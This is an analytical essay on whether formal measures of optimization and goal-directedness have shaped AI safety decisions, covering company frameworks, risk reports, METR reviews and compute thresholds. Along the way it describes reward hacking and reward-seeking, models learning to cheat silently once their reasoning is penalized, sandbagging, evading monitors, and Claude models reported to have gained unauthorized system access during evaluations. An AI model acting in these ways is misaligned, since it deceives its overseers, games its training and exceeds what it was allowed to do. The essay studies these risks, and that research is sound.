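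Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a way to account for changes, not to forecast them. They couldn't have used it to predict which of the three runs with half-reliable hints would turn sycophantic. The simpler method of measuring sycophancy after every few updates would have revealed the problem just as soon.

Part of the second experiment involves a prediction. The researchers chose the 15 features by their correlation with reward before training began, and that correlation generally predicted which way each feature moved. The prediction could have failed, because a feature's link to reward can change as the model learns. Its success is modest evidence that a developer could check before training which traits are likely to hitchhike.

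### Models that could turn out wrong

To forecast, you have to replace w with something you know before the update. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection term is

p(1 − p) × (average w with the trait − average w without it)

where p is the share of answers with the trait. If you assume that w rises with reward, you can predict how the trait will spread from how much reward each kind of answer earns.

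*Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, builds a model of this kind for reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from the more familiar reward hacking. A language model hacks its reward if it gets a high score by doing something its designers didn't intend. It seeks reward if it reasons about what would score well and acts on that reasoning. For example, a language model that considers faking a test result, but decides not to because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it.

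In the post's model, a language model either thinks about reward when it answers or doesn't. Its skill at each approach improves faster the more it uses that approach, and stops improving once performance is perfect. Whichever approach earns more reward becomes more common. Reward-seeking can therefore spread only while it earns more than ordinary problem-solving, which may catch up.

Suppose reward-seeking starts in 1% of answers, earns 0.1 more reward on average than ordinary skill, and has its odds multiplied by e^0.1 at each training step. If ordinary skill improves enough to earn as much reward after 20 steps, reward-seeking stops spreading at about 7% of answers. If that takes 60 steps, reward-seeking reaches about 80%.

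The post predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Thinking about what the grader will reward might help with both coding and chemistry, while a trick for balancing chemical equations helps only with chemistry. If reward-seeking spreads fully from each task to the others, then with four tasks its odds grow four times as fast, and its probability reaches about 97% within the same 20 steps. In the simulations, the number of environments needed for reward-seeking to prevail rose as its starting probability fell, along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot.

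The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. Reward-seeking has to give an advantage on average and transfer between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that improving at a task directly doesn't help the reward-seeking way of doing it, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter wanted the model to include how hard a skill is to learn, since a habit of thinking about the grader might not be worth learning if it only works on top of ordinary skill. Another pointed out that arithmetic also transfers well, so transfer can't be what distinguishes reward-seeking.

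The post proposes testing its model by training language models in which researchers have set the size of the advantage themselves, then adding more kinds of task, but it reports no such experiment. Its ideas have already influenced some people's thinking. A commenter who had used an earlier, informal version of the theory said that version had no concept of how quickly each motivation can improve its reward, and thought the new distinction was probably better. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) used the framework to separate training that changes what a model does from training that changes why it does it. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores the importance of the starting point, since whatever is already common gets the most practice and so tends to stay ahead.

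In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which aims to separate and measure the pressures that make a trait more or less common in training. Like the earlier post, it implies that more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. Here the claim is for a fixed amount of computing power, so the effect can't come merely from training for longer. The researchers report that they verified the framework on several training pipelines. The claim about variety is more informative than showing that the parts add up to the measured change, because it could be false, whereas making the parts add up is the easier task for any decomposition, as with the Price equation.

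The evidence on whether training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another, then looked at whose preference it followed. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) summarizes the result by saying that models increasingly favoured the grader as reinforcement learning progressed. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

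The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the models differ in size and in how much reinforcement learning they went through. A theory of how reward-seeking spreads should explain why the results differ, which would require estimating the theory's quantities for both models. Neither study varied the range of tasks while keeping everything else constant, so neither tests the main prediction.

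### Counting wins

Other researchers have successfully forecast simpler things. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the most important part of the change in a model's parameters grows linearly during training. Its method extends that line from early in training, and reached more than 96% of the usual reasoning performance up to 2.5 times as fast. The result held for 13 models and 10 training algorithms, but the method predicts parameters and performance, not which traits the model will develop.

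Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) give the clearest forecast of a behaviour in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working, then used reinforcement learning to reward the right response. When that response was rare at the start, each run learned it either everywhere or not at all.

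Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues predicted which runs would succeed using a number they could calculate before training. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares a group of attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing about a rare action from a group in which that action never succeeds. They calculated the expected number of groups in which the action would succeed at least once. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning the action. The count predicted success for groups of 4 to 256 attempts and for models with 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. Changing the model size or the training algorithm changed the threshold, but the count still predicted which runs would succeed.

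Suppose an action wins once in 10,000 attempts and each group has eight attempts. The action then wins in about one group in 1,250, and the model needs about 44,000 groups to have an even chance of learning it. In a run as short as Soubki and colleagues' sycophancy experiment, which had 1,600 groups, the action would be expected to win in only one or two.

The 2008 measure also uses the default probability of success, one in 10,000, which gives a win a score of 13.3 bits. You can't predict from that score alone whether training will find the action, because it leaves out the number of attempts. If you know the number of attempts, you can multiply it by the probability directly, so the logarithm is unnecessary.

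## Has a measure changed a safety decision?

Developers can compute some of these measures during training, early enough to stop the run or delay a release. To find out whether a measure has ever changed a decision, a reviewer can choose a decision with a known date and list the quantities mentioned in the reasons its makers gave at the time. The reviewer can then ask whether a different value would have led to a different choice.

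On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections than any earlier Claude model, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Part of the evidence came from a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while people who also had the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. The difference in scores probably influenced the decision, since Anthropic would have found the danger easier to rule out if the two groups had done equally well.

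The trial uses the method of ordinary controlled trials, and Anthropic could have run it even if nobody had ever proposed a formula for optimization. It resembles a measure of optimization in that it ranks plans from worse to better and uses the group without the model as the default, like the untidied room in the robot example. But it measures how far people get with the model's help, not how strongly the model itself pursues anything.

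Choosing training settings isn't usually a safety decision, but it becomes one when, to reduce a danger, a developer accepts a model that is slower, less capable or released later. Using KL penalties nearly qualifies, but developers used them mainly to get better answers. A lab that abandoned a promising run because the model's KL divergence had exceeded a preset limit would be a clear case.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes changes the company made after that disclosure. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The second alignment problem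 is close to what people mean by excessive goal-directedness, but Anthropic diagnosed it from the incidents and described it in words, not with a formal measure.

Outsiders can't tell which numbers mattered to a decision if the developer keeps its reasons private. For example, by mid-July 2026 Anthropic had a model it called Model 2 that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, but it kept Model 2 for internal use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi suggested several good reasons for this, including that the model was specialized for internal work or too dangerous to release.

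### What the company frameworks measure

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant would. One sign of the "Critical" level is that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

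Anthropic uses a similar quantity in its August *Risk Report* (2026), which includes a new threshold for automated AI research. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company checks whether progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up, and concluded that it wasn't yet.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked at the same question with access to extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

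Part of the difficulty, as with the default distribution, is knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a company's progress is 2.2 times as fast as it used to be, but a bigger computing budget would have made it 1.4 times as fast without AI. AI has then made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The company can observe its old pace, but not the pace it would have today without its models.

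Google DeepMind's framework has the category closest to goal-directedness. Its September 2025 version includes levels of "instrumental reasoning" for models that might work against human control. A model reaches the first level when it is good enough at understanding its own situation and evading basic oversight that the company can't rule out serious interference without further safeguards. Google DeepMind researchers developed 16 tests for this, eleven of situational awareness and five of stealth. The levels don't use MEG, although one of MEG's developers, Tom Everitt, works at Google DeepMind, so the company could easily have learned about it.

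These thresholds depend on what models can do in tests, how much they help people, and how much they speed up research. None of the thresholds uses a formal measure of optimization or goal-directedness.

The most prominent formula in this kind of work is METR's time horizon. METR gives models tasks that take skilled people known amounts of time, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5, in August 2025, this was 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR (2026) listed the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 among its evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's sabotage risk in March. The time horizon measures capability, and a model could have a long one without pursuing any goal beyond the task it was given.

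Even capability has become harder to measure. According to its June summary on Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and found no upper bound on what it could do. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background knowledge and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

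Different tests can also give very different impressions of the same model. As thezvi noted, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on a general capability index, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5.

Scoring a model in bits requires the default probability of the result it achieves, and nobody knows how to estimate that for, say, completing a month of research. This makes bits hard to use in place of tests on which models already score near the maximum, even though a score in bits has no ceiling in principle.

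Even a precise threshold may not settle a decision. thezvi expects a lab to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat an obviously dangerous model as if it had crossed the threshold.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Anthropic's August report also argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains the structure of the argument. Anthropic splits misalignment into types, such as known and unknown, and treats the risk from each type as a product:

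risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Anthropic mostly fills in this formula with words rather than numbers. For known misalignment, it rates the probability "high", because it has seen examples, and rates both the expected harm and the unprevented share "low". Readers may interpret these ratings very differently. If one reader takes "low" to mean a factor of 0.1 and another 0.01, the product of the two lows is 0.01 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. Like the Price equation, the formula holds whatever the facts are, so the conclusion depends on the estimates that go into it.

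The most important of these estimates is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving evidence. Much of the rest of the argument relies on this, because Anthropic treats the lack of evidence for serious misalignment as a sign that the models aren't seriously misaligned.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's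 monitoring was weaker than it appeared from public evidence.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

A measure of optimization could have helped most by providing the upper bound that Soares asked for in 2018. No theorem shows that a model below some score can't carry out a long sabotage plan unnoticed. If one did, researchers could compute a model's score and have a much better reason to believe that its capabilities were limited.

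A measure of goal-directedness might have helped with another part of the argument. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both claim that the models had "no dangerous coherent misaligned goals". You could in principle use MEG to test whether any harmful goal predicts a model's choices better than chance. But this would be at least as hard as computing MEG for an agent on a server, and a low score would be little evidence of what a model with this much freedom does elsewhere.

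METR's approach to this question depends on judgement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Both are probably more useful to know about an agent than its score for one candidate goal.

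KL divergence could make a more modest contribution by showing whether a company checks enough of a model's work to notice deliberate underperformance. Suppose an honest model leaves a certain kind of flaw in 1% of its safety research tasks, while a deliberately underperforming model leaves it in 2%. The divergence between them is about 0.0056 bits per task, so a reviewer would typically need to check about 1,200 tasks before the evidence favoured deliberate underperformance by 100 to one. But the reviewer would need to know the honest model's rate, and any statistician could plan the same check without a theory of optimization.

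More information about the monitoring would have been more useful. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to attempt harmful actions several times, which would give monitors several chances to catch it. If a monitor has an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one out of ten. If every attempt exploits the same blind spot, so that the monitor catches either all of them or none, its chance of catching any is still 20%. Deliberately testing the monitor can show which case is closer to the truth, but a score for the model's optimization can't.

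### Restraint in training on written reasoning

The phrase "optimization pressure" has clearly influenced one important decision, whether to train models on their written reasoning. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, which people or other models can check for signs of bad intentions. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, for instance by making the tests finish early, while another model read its reasoning. When they penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it. They recommended against putting strong optimization pressure directly on the reasoning of frontier models.

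When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, it said it didn't want to train the chain of thought to comply with policies or please users. In July 2025 more than forty researchers, including some at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. Following that advice is a safety decision by the earlier standard, because the developer gives up an easy way to make the reasoning look better.

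The recommendation had no formula for optimization pressure, and developers could adopt it without one. The word "strong" causes more difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that, because of a technical error, its grading code had seen the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic returned to the subject in its August report, and thezvi's heading for that part describes the exposure to grading pressure as "quite a lot". The 8% figure measures exposure, but not how much the exposure changed the model. A grader could see the reasoning and ignore it, which would exert no pressure, or it could severely punish a few phrases, which might exert a great deal.

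Researchers have made more progress in measuring the results of optimization. In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The score is the share of bad cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of good cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. They found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use didn't noticeably make models harder to monitor.

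The selection term that Soubki and colleagues used could measure the pressure itself. Suppose a model openly plans to cheat in 10% of its answers, cheats silently in 2% and is honest in the other 88%. Cheating earns reward, but the grader penalizes any mention of it:

| | Share before | Factor w | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and mentions it | 10% | 0.4 | 4% |
| Cheats silently | 2% | 2 | 4% |
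| Honest | 88% | 1.045 | 92% |

The selection term is −6 percentage points for openly planned cheating and +2 for silent cheating. Someone who reads only the reasoning sees cheating fall by more than half. If a second update favours the three kinds of answer in the same proportions, open cheating falls to 1.5% and silent cheating rises to 7.6%. Total cheating is then higher than after the first update, and most of it does not appear in the reasoning.

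No developer appears to have published selection terms like these for reasoning. Doing so would also require a way to recognize silent cheating. Baker and colleagues could do this in their experiments because they knew which tricks the model was using, but in ordinary training the silent cases are the hardest to find.

### Compute thresholds

Legislators have used a much simpler measure, the amount of computation that goes into training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can apply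 it to a model below the threshold or change the threshold.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California used the same threshold in SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026.

Compute passes the counterfactual check because, without a number, developers and regulators would argue about which models a law on "very powerful models" covered. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones. A developer can calculate this figure before training begins, using only the size of the model and the amount of data.

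But compute measures what goes into training. A model trained on random text for 10²⁵ operations would reach the threshold even though it was useless. A capable model can also fall below the threshold. Training compute is commonly estimated as six operations per active parameter per token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on that model and released in January 2025, rivalled OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and programming.

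California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that relied on compute and training cost. He thought smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. Training compute also leaves out what happens when people use the model, such as generating 16 answers and keeping the best one.

Legislators accepted these weaknesses because they needed a number that companies can calculate and regulators can check. To replace compute, a measure of optimization would have to track danger better without giving companies much freedom to choose their own baseline. That may be hard, since a Toyota Corolla can score 12 bits or more than 200 depending on the baseline.

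### A limit on optimization

In *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025), Maier, Maier and David propose limiting optimization directly. They argue that developers can never write down exactly what they want, and that a trained model doesn't exactly satisfy even the objective they do write down. The model falls short because its capacity is limited, its data is only a sample of the world, and training stops before finding the best solution. Maier and colleagues think that with enough optimization, the gap between the proxy and the real goal could become disastrous, especially if a capable system also learns to resist correction.

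They represent stronger optimization as selecting a smaller top fraction of possible models, ranked by the proxy. This is very close to the 2008 measure, because a smaller fraction means a higher minimum score in bits.

Maier and colleagues rely on mathematical results that, like those of Kwa and colleagues, depend on how often the gap between proxy and goal is extremely large. In the worst case, more optimization does active harm. They argue that nobody can tell in advance which case applies, because nobody can write the real goal as a formula. They therefore want a "principled limit" on optimization, and suggest either stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity, but they don't suggest a figure.

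It is hard to see how to leave a margin before a point that nobody can locate. The top fraction doesn't solve this problem, because a lab that trains one frontier model can't easily estimate what share of the models it might have produced would have done at least as well. Even with that estimate, no single number of bits would be safe for every proxy, because 30 bits can produce a large gain or almost none, depending on the proxy's error.

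The limit would therefore need to use both how strongly training has optimized and how well the proxy tracks the real goal, as Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's guarantee does. People can judge a sample of answers, so a developer can estimate the correlation between the proxy and the real goal without a formula for the real goal. A developer can therefore sometimes find a point that comes before the breaking point, though Maier and colleagues may be right that nobody can find the breaking point itself in advance.

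This is still far from a limit on general-purpose AI. The guarantee concerns average value, and a catastrophe could be so rare that the people judging the sample never see it. Estimating the correlation is also much harder for an agent that works for days than for short answers. The limits Maier and colleagues suggest would be easier to enforce, but a regulator would have to state them as a number of training steps or parameters, which, like compute, are simple measures of input.

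### How far the search went

No formal measure of optimization or goal-directedness appears to have determined any of these decisions. The search covered the thresholds in three companies' frameworks, the main claims in Anthropic's February and August risk reports, METR's assessments, European and American compute rules, and the recommendation about written reasoning. It didn't cover every technical report that developers publish with their models, or the policies of Chinese developers.

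It also couldn't cover reasons that companies keep private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers progress faster. A company that stopped a training run because of its KL divergence might well keep that secret too.

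People who defend this research can reply that theory usually affects decisions late and indirectly. Their best example may be Leo Gao, who led the 2022 study of KL divergence and co-wrote Baker and colleagues' 2025 warning about written reasoning. Measuring overoptimization quite possibly made the later danger easier to recognize. But the warning was based on its own experiment, which would have been just as convincing to someone who had never heard of KL divergence.

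The defenders also reasonably point out that the leading companies only began to publish safety frameworks in 2023, so there are just three years of such decisions to trace.

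## Do informal notions suffice?

Perhaps researchers don't need a formal measure if no safety decision has depended on one. Turner has also questioned whether there is anything exact to measure. In a footnote to *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), he asked how often people say that they are worried about "goal-directed optimizers", aren't sure exactly what those are, and so are going to work on deconfusion. He found this weird but couldn't quite say why.

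One commenter argued that people who want to deconfuse the idea of optimization don't have enough evidence that this "vibe bundle" is a natural thing that needs a formula. It might just be an abstraction that helps in some situations, like the concept of a chair. The commenter compared them to someone who points to a spot on a blank map, declares that a dragon lives there, and then admits to not knowing what a dragon is.

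Turner's own complaint is mostly about misleading names, including "optimization pressure", "utility" and "agents". He quotes an old memo by Drew McDermott, an AI researcher (not the MacDermott who developed MEG), about programmers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott advised them to call it G0034 and see whether they could still persuade anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. If Yudkowsky had called his 2008 measure G0034 instead of "optimization power", readers would have known only that it was minus the logarithm of a default probability, and he would have had to show them how it related to danger.

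Turner wants people to replace loose words like "optimal" with descriptions of what actually happens, at least in their own heads. Another commenter asked people to stop saying "optimize" and describe the feedback loop instead: its steps, where it operates, whether its effect changes over time, and what else it affects. You could explain the sycophancy experiment without measuring optimization or using the word, by saying that copying reliable hints earned reward, so the updates made copying more common.

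Turner also wrote that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to "subtle word games". A commenter replied that misleading terms are hardly evidence that the arguments depend on them. The commenter said you could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" in one well-known argument and lose nothing. Turner disagreed, but his revised essay, *Danger of suggestive terminology*, omits the accusation and keeps the footnote.

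### Goals without numbers

MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance, which is also a practical alternative to measurement. If you can predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, you can keep assuming this without measuring how goal-directed the computer is. For Dennett, something has goals only in relation to someone trying to predict it this way.

Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that an observer can only guess at. On the second, it is more like having style or talent. Searching for the true amount of goal-directedness inside a system makes most sense on the first view. MEG fits the second better, because it only measures how well a goal predicts behaviour.

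In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), John McCarthy argued that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. He thought that demanding a definition that works in every possible state of the world subjects them to "unjustified destruction by Socratic inquisition". If "optimizer" is a concept of this kind, Filan's bottle cap doesn't show a flaw in it, though it may show that people shouldn't apply it to bottle caps.

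Even so, you need some idea of when talk of goals is justified. Jonathan Bennett suggested a condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal may seek food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The goal is what they have in common, so mentioning it helps explain the behavior. By this standard, we don't need to mention a goal to explain a simple thermostat, because one mechanism explains every time it closes the switch.

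Some alignment researchers have also reasoned about goals informally. In 2018 Shah pointed out that you can describe any behaviour, even a robot's constant twitching, as maximizing some utility function. The theorems about expected utility therefore don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed in the worrying sense. He used intuitions and examples to discuss that sense. In 2020 Richard Ngo listed six traits that make a system more of an agent, including planning, coherence and flexibility. He treated each as a matter of degree and offered the list as a starting point, not a complete definition.

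### Steering in Yudkowsky's recent work

Yudkowsky now makes his case without the 2008 measure. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares describe intelligence as the work of predicting and steering the world. An online supplement to the book, *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, compares intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but all turn another kind of energy into motion.

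The supplement has a formula for prediction. Suppose you score forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened. For an event with an 80% chance, a forecaster who says 100% scores 0.8 on average, while one who honestly says 80% scores only 0.68, so exaggerating improves the score. If you use the logarithm of the probability instead, the honest forecaster averages −0.72 bits and one who says 90% averages −0.79. Someone who says 100% will eventually be wrong and lose infinitely many bits.

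There is no such formula for steering. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to argue that an effective agent acts as though it has a utility function, but the theorem doesn't measure how strongly the agent steers. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program that reliably beats people, and Yudkowsky used almost the same example in 2008. They don't mention bits of optimization here, though it would have been a natural place to do so. They say readers can evaluate the book's arguments without even the mathematics of prediction.

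*Resources for Chapter 3* also treats wanting informally, saying that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting to obstacles. Soares explained this earlier in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. You wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but you might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

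The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thinks that describing AI as wanting things "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". In *Computers Don't Want* (2025), he argues that a computer only follows instructions, and that its complexity shouldn't be mistaken for desire. A commenter asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. A formal measure wouldn't do much to settle this disagreement, because Fortnow accepts that AI can seem to pursue goals. He could accept any MEG score and still say it reflects training rather than independent agency.

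A measure might help more with a disagreement described in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, a critical post about the book. An earlier MIRI paper argued that some tasks require AIs to reach "a certain level of goal-directedness and general capability", and that this level is enough for catastrophe if the AI is misaligned. The critic has very different intuitions about which tasks those are, and thinks neither side can do much more to explain the disagreement than trade comparisons. If both sides agreed on how to measure the level, they could at least check whether a model that does a given task has reached it. They would still need a reason to believe that this level is dangerous.

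### The dispute over "mesa-optimizer"

Informal terms can also leave people arguing about different things without noticing. *Risks from Learned Optimization* introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that is itself an optimizer, meaning it searches internally for options that score well on some objective. Other people use the term for almost any trained model that seems to have its own goals.

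Turner includes "mesa objective" in his list of misleading terms. A commenter on his essay with the username "mesaoptimizer" no longer endorses the term. Soares corrects a similar misunderstanding in *What I mean by "alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all"*. He denies claiming that any practical AI will be neatly organized around a single objective, with a "goal slot" where developers could put a better one.

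Suppose two people disagree about whether a neural network that plays chess is a mesa-optimizer. The network chooses each move directly, and no program around it examines future positions. One person calls it a mesa-optimizer because it steers the game towards checkmate, while the other disagrees because nobody has shown that it searches. Once they explain what they mean, they may find that they agree about the steering and can investigate whether the network searches. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues looked inside the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, and found that it represented good moves two turns ahead and that these representations affected its choice of move. This is some evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it performs a general search.

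An exact definition of search helped here, but a numerical score wouldn't have. The 2008 measure and MEG depend only on behaviour and its results, so they would give the network the same score as an enormous table of positions and replies that produced exactly the same moves.

People may not need a definition. A commenter on Turner's essay argued that when people try to define terms like "optimization pressure", their definitions usually don't match how they use the words, even if the underlying intuition is right. The commenter preferred to ask for an example. Someone who says that unbounded optimization leads to taking over the world might give the example of an AI that wants to make as many left shoes as possible and can always use more resources. You can then ask whether anything like current AI would want this.

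This works well in conversation but less well when reading, because the author isn't there to supply the example. Another commenter found that keeping track of several possible meanings took a lot of working memory and was basically impossible when tired. Turner estimates that he wasted about 3,000 hours because of misleading words.

### A thermostat, Deep Blue and a language model agent

Does a thermostat optimize? Yudkowsky and Soares's *The Road to Wanting* starts with one that turns on the heating below 70°F and the air conditioning above 74°F. It keeps a house within that range in all sorts of weather, so it steers the temperature in a very simple way. But it doesn't predict what will happen, compare possible actions, or learn. If its thermometer gets stuck at 67°F, it will run the heating forever.

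Some animals are only a little more flexible. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre waited until a digger wasp had gone to inspect her burrow, then moved the cricket she had left at the entrance. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and she did the same each of the forty times Fabre repeated the experiment. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions.

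Deep Blue does compare actions by their consequences, but only on a chessboard. It could not stop someone from unplugging it. A language model agent that fixes software can read an error message, abandon its first idea and try another, and it can do this on many kinds of tasks. All three systems steer, but Deep Blue compares actions far more thoroughly than the thermostat, and the agent can deal with the widest range of obstacles. Someone who says a thermostat isn't an optimizer probably means that it doesn't plan, which nobody disputes.

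Now try the 2008 measure. Suppose that without a thermostat the house is equally likely to be at any whole number of degrees from 40 to 99. Five of those 60 temperatures are in the right range, so each reading within it scores log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. The weekly total depends on how many readings count as independent. The other two systems need assumptions as well:

| What happened | Default | Score in bits |
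|---|---|---|
| Thermostat works for a week | One independent temperature a day | 25 |
| Thermostat works for a week | One independent temperature an hour | 602 |
| Deep Blue wins a game | Random moves would win one game in a million | 20 |
| Agent fixes a bug | A weaker model would fix it one time in eight | 3 |
| Agent fixes a bug | Random text, where only one 20-token fix works | 332 |

The agent can rank first or last, depending on the defaults. Even with one reading a day, the thermostat scores higher over a week than Deep Blue does for winning a chess game.

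MEG avoids some of these choices by comparing a system's decisions with random ones. If we simplify by treating each decision separately and assuming that only one option is right, a thermostat that always chooses correctly between heating, cooling and doing nothing scores 1.6 bits per decision. Deep Blue scores 4.9 if it always finds the best of 30 legal moves. The small language model that Arghal and colleagues tested scored about 1.8 bits per move on their easiest grids, by the same kind of calculation. But these figures mostly reflect the number of options, so a heater with 100 power settings that always picked the right one would score 6.6 bits, more than Deep Blue.

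MEG handles the stuck thermometer well. If the house needs heating, cooling and neither equally often, a thermostat that always heats is right a third of the time. Random choice would do as well, so the thermostat scores zero for keeping the house comfortable. Anyone who knew how the thermostat worked could have predicted the failure, but the score also shows that the thermostat has lost all its ability to steer.

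To calculate the numbers, people have to state the default, the period and the available options, which they can easily leave vague in conversation. But the numbers don't measure the range of obstacles each system can overcome, which seemed to be the most important difference in the informal comparison. You could measure that more directly by choosing 20 things that might go wrong and counting how many each system recovers from. The result would depend on which 20 you chose, though, and a thermostat would do very well if they were all cold nights.

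### Engines and chairs

The disagreement over whether formulas are worth pursuing is partly about whether optimization is a single kind of thing. The comparison with engines suggests that it could be, even if optimizers have little in common inside. Engineers measure the power of every engine in watts. In 1824, Sadi Carnot found a limit on how much of its heat any heat engine can turn into work, whatever it is made of. For an engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin, the limit is one half. Other categories, such as chairs, have no known law of this kind.

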